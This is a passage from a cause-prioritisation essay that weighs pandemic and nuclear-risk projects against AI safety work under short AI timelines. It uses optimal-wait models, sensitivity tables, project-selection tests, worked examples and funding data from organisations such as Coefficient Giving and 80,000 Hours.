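Someone who cares only about existential risk can use the same approach by replacing the death rate with the existential hazard h and assuming that the future is permanently safe after a good launch. The best wait is then (1/r) × ln[A₀(h + r)/h]. The table compares the two cases for an AI risk that falls by 10 per cent of its current level each year.

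| Risk of launching today | Best wait for people alive today | Best wait for existential risk, h = 0.09% | Best wait for existential risk, h = 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 23 years | 10 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 30 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 39 years | 25 years |

The columns differ so much because ordinary death is far more common than existential catastrophe. An elderly person may well die during a 20-year delay, but humanity probably won't. Bostrom planned to analyse existential risk too, but left it for later work that he said might never get done.

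His more detailed model is relevant to both columns. He expects safety research to speed up sharply once developers have an AGI they can test directly, with very rapid progress for weeks or months and fairly rapid progress for about another year. Progress would then slow because researchers would have solved the easier problems. A year's delay once AGI exists should lower A much more than a year's delay beforehand, so in his models the best policy is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully.

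This supports Amodei's argument that a slowdown is worth more now than it was in 2023, but it also suggests that the most valuable year to slow down is still to come. Bostrom thinks waiting at that stage would also be risky, because near-AGI systems are more likely to raise death rates than lower them at first. For instance, they could spread the ability to make biological weapons or trigger a major war.

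### Which assumptions move the answer most

The baseline for comparing the inputs is a five-year timeline, an A of 10 per cent, Ord's figure for engineered pandemics and a multiple of 10. With these inputs, a unit of pandemic work is worth 0.15 times as much as a unit of AI safety work. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time. In the row for return shape, the multiple of 10 is taken as an estimate for a 20-year timeline and adjusted for five years. In the row for persistence, the effects of pandemic work are assumed to last for the rest of the century.

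| Input | Range tried | Relative value of pandemic work | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly hazard, h | 0.00013% to 0.34% | 0.0006 to 1.5 | 2,600 times |
| AI transition risk, A | 50% down to 1% | 0.017 to 1.7 | 100 times |
| Effectiveness multiple, m | 1 to 100 | 0.015 to 1.5 | 100 times |
| Returns to alignment work | Logarithmic to long sequences | 0.04 to 2.7 | 70 times |
| Chance the hazard persists, q | 0 to 0.5, for 100 years | 0.15 to 1.6 | 11 times |
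| Timeline, T | 5 to 50 years | 0.15 to 1.5 | 10 times |

The order depends partly on the ranges. The range for h runs from the tournament superforecasters' estimate to the case in which AI speeds up biology tenfold. Without the speed-up, the top of the range is still about 260 times the bottom, so h stays first. The positions of A and m are less certain, because the range of 1 to 100 for m is a guess, and anyone comparing two particular projects should be able to narrow it.

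The timeline affects the comparison least, which is surprising given how much effort forecasters put into estimating it. Moving from a 50-year to a 5-year timeline would change the comparison less than switching from Ord's estimate of pandemic risk to the superforecasters'.

Any one row, set to the favourable end of its range, can also put pandemic work ahead of AI safety. But the inputs aren't independent. If AI makes biology ten times faster within a few years, it is probably powerful enough to be more dangerous itself. Raising h tenfold takes the relative value from 0.15 to 1.5, but also raising A from 10 to 50 per cent brings it back down to 0.17.

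Nuclear work starts much further behind. On Ord's figure, the same starting assumptions make a unit of it worth 0.0045 times as much as a unit of AI safety work, and varying any one of A, m, returns, persistence or the timeline within its range doesn't make the two equal. Including the damage a survivable war could do to the AI transition, using the earlier example of a war that raises A from 10 to 20 per cent, increases the value to about 0.04. On a five-year timeline, nuclear work would then need a multiple of around 270 to match AI safety, instead of about 2,200.

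## Using the result to choose projects

A multiple of 270 is a very high bar for nuclear work in general, but donors fund particular projects, and two projects within one cause can respond to a short timeline in opposite ways. If the transition is five years away instead of 20, a year of work on today's AI models may be about four times as valuable, while a scholarship that takes a school leaver through eight years of study is useless for getting alignment research done in time. Both projects count as AI safety, so a donor who compared only causes might prefer the scholarship to a mask stockpile that could be ready next year.

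Rethink Priorities' *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* also recommends judging projects case by case. Four tests cover most of what the timeline changes.

### Four tests for a project

Lead time is the first thing to consider because it can rule a project out. It starts when someone decides to fund the work, so it includes hiring, negotiating and getting permission as well as the technical part.

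The next test is how long the benefit lasts. One reader of the Rethink Priorities article gave the example of insecticide-treated bednets, which last about three years. AI should hardly affect a decision to buy them unless it is likely to solve malaria within about four years. For the same reason, a short timeline reduces the value of an arms agreement that lapses after ten years less than it reduces the value of permanent disarmament.

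A project may also improve the AI transition itself. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours applies a good test for this to its own work, asking "How much does this work help make AI go better?" rather than how closely the work is related to AI (*We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, 2025). ALLFED (2025), the resilient-foods organisation, argues that backup plans for food and infrastructure are part of a defence against dangerous AI. People can claim some benefit of this kind for almost any project, so it is worth asking for a specific mechanism. It is also easy to count the same benefit twice. For example, N already includes pandemics that terrorists cause with AI's help.

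Finally, some projects can start later without much loss. Suppose a project takes ten years to produce results, and TAI is equally likely to be five or 30 years away. If the project starts now, its results will be in place for an average of 10 years before TAI. If it starts in five years, the average falls to 7.5. Waiting therefore loses a quarter of the benefit but frees five years of budget for urgent work. If the later date is 15 years away instead of 30, waiting loses the entire benefit.

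### Six examples

| Project | Lead time | How long the benefit lasts | Effect on the AI transition | Cost of starting later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiling protective equipment | Target of end of 2027; 2–3 years to win one government's commitment | About 5 years for filters, often 10 for masks | Makes AI takeover by pathogen harder | Low, unless a pandemic comes first |
| Pathogen early warning | Target of end of 2027 | As long as someone pays for it | Same as above | Low, unless a pandemic comes first |
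| Germicidal ultraviolet light | No reliable estimate | Many years, with upkeep | Same as above | High, because the steps come in order |
| Major arsenal reductions | No reliable estimate | Until countries rebuild | May build trust between governments | High, for the same reason |
| Alignment research on current models | Days for some experiments, unknown for use in products | Until developers change how they build AI | Direct | High if TAI is near, lower if it is far off |
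| Training new AI safety researchers | Depends on the trainee | A career | Direct | High if TAI is far off, because growth compounds |

The two target dates for the pandemic projects come from *The four pillars*, a biodefence plan by Andrew Snyder-Beattie (ASB), the colleague Cotra relied on. He thinks a concerted effort could stockpile 30 million reusable respirators for critical workers in the United States by the end of 2027, for less than $500 million. In November 2026, that deadline was about 14 months away, and he cites no earlier project of this size that moved so fast.

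Going through a government would take longer. BlueDot Impact's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* outlines a two-to-three-year campaign to get one country to commit to a stockpile. If buying and distributing the masks took another year, they would be available for only one or two years of a five-year timeline, compared with nearly four for a stockpile ready in 14 months.

Snyder-Beattie's budget works out at about $17 a mask, but the usual price is $20 to $40, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*. He expects a dedicated effort to lower the price, and some overseas manufacturers already claim to sell them for less than $5. The federation says the masks often last ten years in storage but their filters typically last five, so a stockpile also needs money for new filters halfway through.

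Masks help only if people know when to wear them. An airborne disease that stayed symptomless for years, as HIV does, could infect most of the world before anyone realised it was dangerous. Early-warning programmes would look for unfamiliar genetic material in routine samples. Snyder-Beattie aims to recognise any new pathogen at least a month before it has infected most people. If infections double every three days, it must be caught when about 0.1 per cent of people have had it, because nine more doublings take 27 days and bring the total to 51 per cent. He thinks initial programmes could probably do this by the end of 2027 for less than about $100 million a year. Most of the cost is for running the system from year to year, so little of the money would be wasted if TAI arrived early.

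Germicidal ultraviolet light has no comparable date. Far-UVC, the most promising kind, could disinfect the air in ordinary buildings, but *Exploring Far-UVC* notes that researchers still lack data on how safe and effective it is in real use. Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* explains that progress is slow because companies won't pay for expensive trials that would help their competitors just as much, and because nobody coordinates the research. Even after good trials, building owners would still have to trust the lamps and install them.

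A guidebook might provide clean air sooner than the lamps. Snyder-Beattie suggests one that would let untrained people turn a building into a clean room within two weeks, perhaps by making filters out of household insulation and using the furnace fan to push air through them. He isn't sure this is possible, but if it is, he thinks the guidebook could be ready by the end of 2027 for $5 to $10 million a year. A short timeline therefore weakens the case for the lamps much more than the case for the guidebook.

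There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of how long major arsenal reductions take, either. The three-year negotiation in the earlier example was invented, and it left out the time countries need to dismantle warheads and check that the other side has done so. Work on managing a crisis should be quicker. As an example of such work, Carnegie Corporation of New York, a large foundation, lists a $680,000 award to the Atlantic Council for new tools to control escalation.

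Alignment research on current models can produce results quickly. Anthropic's automated researchers, for example, found their best methods within 48 hours. But a company still has to confirm that a method works on its largest models and then use it, and there's no good estimate of how long that takes. If TAI is 20 years away, later researchers could probably do much of this work better on newer systems.

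Training takes longer to produce results, and it uses the time of people who could be doing research now. Suppose an experienced researcher spends six months training someone, who is ready after a year and then does half as much research as the mentor would. If TAI is two years away, the trainee contributes the equivalent of six months of the mentor's work, so the field gains nothing. If it is five years away, the trainee contributes two years' worth, four times what the mentor gave up. Someone who already has the right skills and needs only a few weeks of preparation would be worth training even on the two-year timeline.

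### What to drop if AI comes soon

Denkenberger applied similar reasoning to nuclear war and pandemics. He suggested that work on them might stay about as important as before, since AI probably makes both more likely, but that people should choose different projects. He would move away from building up the two fields and from changes that are likely to take a long time, such as major arsenal reductions and wide adoption of germicidal ultraviolet light or better air filtration.

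For nuclear war, he would focus on preventing a war that AI-enabled weapons systems or AI-related tensions might cause, and on helping people survive one. For pandemics, he favours keeping AI from helping attackers, detecting outbreaks early, and preparing to scale up protection quickly once an outbreak begins.

This mostly agrees with the four tests. Denkenberger works on resilient foods himself, so he has an interest in the survival projects, but their short lead times support his advice. The case for dropping slow projects is weaker, because it depends on how likely a late transition is. The table returns to the forecaster who gave 55, 25 and 20 per cent to waits of 5, 15 and 60 years. It shows the covered years for masks that take one year to stockpile and last ten, and for ultraviolet lamps that take ten years to become common and then stay in use. (The ten-year lead time is invented.)

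| Project | T = 5 | T = 15 | T = 60 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks, started now | 4 | 10 | 10 | 6.7 |
| Masks, started in five years | 0 | 9 | 10 | 4.25 |
| Lamps, started now | 0 | 5 | 50 | 11.25 |
| Lamps, started in five years | 0 | 0 | 45 | 9 |

The lamps have more covered years on average, even though this person thinks TAI will probably arrive before the lamps do any good. If the two projects cost the same and cut the yearly risk equally, a donor who can fund only one should choose the lamps.

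If a donor can fund one project now and the other in five years, the order makes almost no difference. Starting with the masks gives 15.7 covered years in total (6.7 + 9), and starting with the lamps gives 15.5 (11.25 + 4.25). Starting with the masks would be clearly better if AI makes the next few years more dangerous than later ones, or if 20 per cent is too high an estimate of the chance of a 60-year wait.

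### Planning for several timelines at once

A donor can compare any two projects by averaging over the timeline scenarios this way. Forethought lists some strategies that do best on longer timelines, including outreach to students, support for politicians still in junior offices, and building up an AI safety field in China. Detailed plans that use today's techniques do best on short timelines.

Leaving long-timeline work for later makes sense for projects that lose little by waiting, because they will still be possible if AI turns out to be far away, whereas work for short timelines has to happen now. But Forethought points out that delay harms some long-timeline work. For example, a politician who needs 15 years to reach high office won't get there any faster if supporters wait five years to help.

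A whole field has to divide its effort between scenarios. If returns are logarithmic within each scenario, the best share for each is proportional to p × g, where p is its probability and g is the value of a given percentage increase in effort there. Suppose TAI has a 40 per cent chance of coming early and a 60 per cent chance of coming late, and g is 1.5 in the early scenario and 1 in the late one. Then p × g is 0.6 for both, so the field should divide its effort equally.

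Each person or donor need not split their own effort in half. If the field already spends 80 per cent of its money on the early scenario, the next small donor should support work on the late one. People can also specialise according to what they can do. Someone at a leading AI company could change a safety policy this month, while a student may need years to reach such a position, so the two should plan for different dates even if they agree on the forecast. Forethought's advice that direct workers lean towards shorter timelines and funders towards longer ones follows the same logic.

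The choice of project also depends on views about AI risk. If AI is dangerous only when it arrives unusually early, most of the preventable risk is in the early scenarios. But if an early transition would almost certainly end badly whatever people do, preparing for a late one may achieve more.

### What funders and advisers have done

80,000 Hours announced in April 2025 that it would focus its new work on helping the transition to AGI go well. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and now planned to do little or no new research on careers in areas unrelated to AI. It kept its existing articles online and still covers biosecurity where AI is involved. It acknowledged that this would leave other causes more neglected, and saw room for a new organisation to give careers advice on biosecurity or nuclear security.

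The original announcement referred to AGI by 2030. Sometime after January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed this to "within the next decade" but kept the new strategy. It made the change because it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) has increased its spending very quickly, as it explains in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

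| Commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

Shorter timelines are one of its reasons for moving faster. Another is that new donors may soon enter the field, and organisations need time to grow before they can use large sums well. One of its AI teams plans specifically for TAI within the next few years, while the others spread their work across different timelines. It thinks most of its work would be worth doing even if TAI is a long way off.

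Coefficient Giving takes short AI timelines very seriously, and it has also increased its spending on pandemics. Its biosecurity work has grown at least fivefold in two years. In its 2026 call for biosecurity proposals, it gave as one reason the danger that AI will make new biological weapons easier to develop.

Other funders have concentrated more heavily on AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an outside analysis, estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $29.4 million to AI that year, $2.6 million to biosecurity and $0.16 million to other global catastrophic risks. The Long-Term Future Fund supports "a small amount of non AI/bio work", according to a reply on its behalf in *Does the Long-Term Future Fund provide funding for anything besides AI* (2025).

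### Has other funding fallen?

By Coefficient Giving's figures, its yearly biosecurity spending has risen by more than $120 million since 2024. That increase is more than all the philanthropic funding for nuclear issues in any year from 2016 to 2021. A reader of the Rethink Priorities article believed that funding for non-AI existential risk "has fallen dramatically", but that doesn't seem to be true of biosecurity.

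Nuclear funding fell sharply, but mostly before the recent shift to short timelines. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* gives totals of $83.7 million for 2018 and $27.2 million for 2021. In *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap*, Todd (2024) says annual funding fell from $50 million to $30 million because the MacArthur Foundation withdrew. FTX's charitable fund planned to replace about $10 million a year of the lost funding, but FTX collapsed. The decline also began much earlier. The number of foundations funding international security dropped from 75 in 1984 to 25 in 1994, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Reclaiming relevance*.

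Some money has since come back. In April 2025, Carnegie and several other funders launched a consortium to support nuclear research, with $10.2 million to spend over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). That is about a quarter of the yearly loss Todd described, if all of it is new money. Comparable totals for the years after 2021 don't seem to exist, so it isn't clear whether nuclear funding as a whole has recovered or fallen further.

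The claim fits smaller fields better. Denkenberger (2025) warned in *ALLFED emergency appeal* that the organisation would have to halve its budget without new support, and mentioned that funders were shifting towards AI safety. The analysis of the Survival and Flourishing Fund also found that many groups the fund had supported earlier now work mainly on AI. Its author thinks the fund used to give more to nuclear risk and general resilience, but hasn't analysed the earlier years in the same detail.

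Low funding makes the next dollar more valuable, but that alone doesn't put nuclear work ahead. If nuclear philanthropy is still about $30 million a year, Coefficient Giving alone is on track to spend more than 30 times as much on AI safety. With logarithmic returns and equally difficult problems, nuclear work's multiple would be a little over 30, about an eighth of the 270 it needs on a five-year timeline. So a nuclear project would have to be around eight times as effective as this simple estimate implies, unless the donor thinks nuclear war is more dangerous than Ord does.
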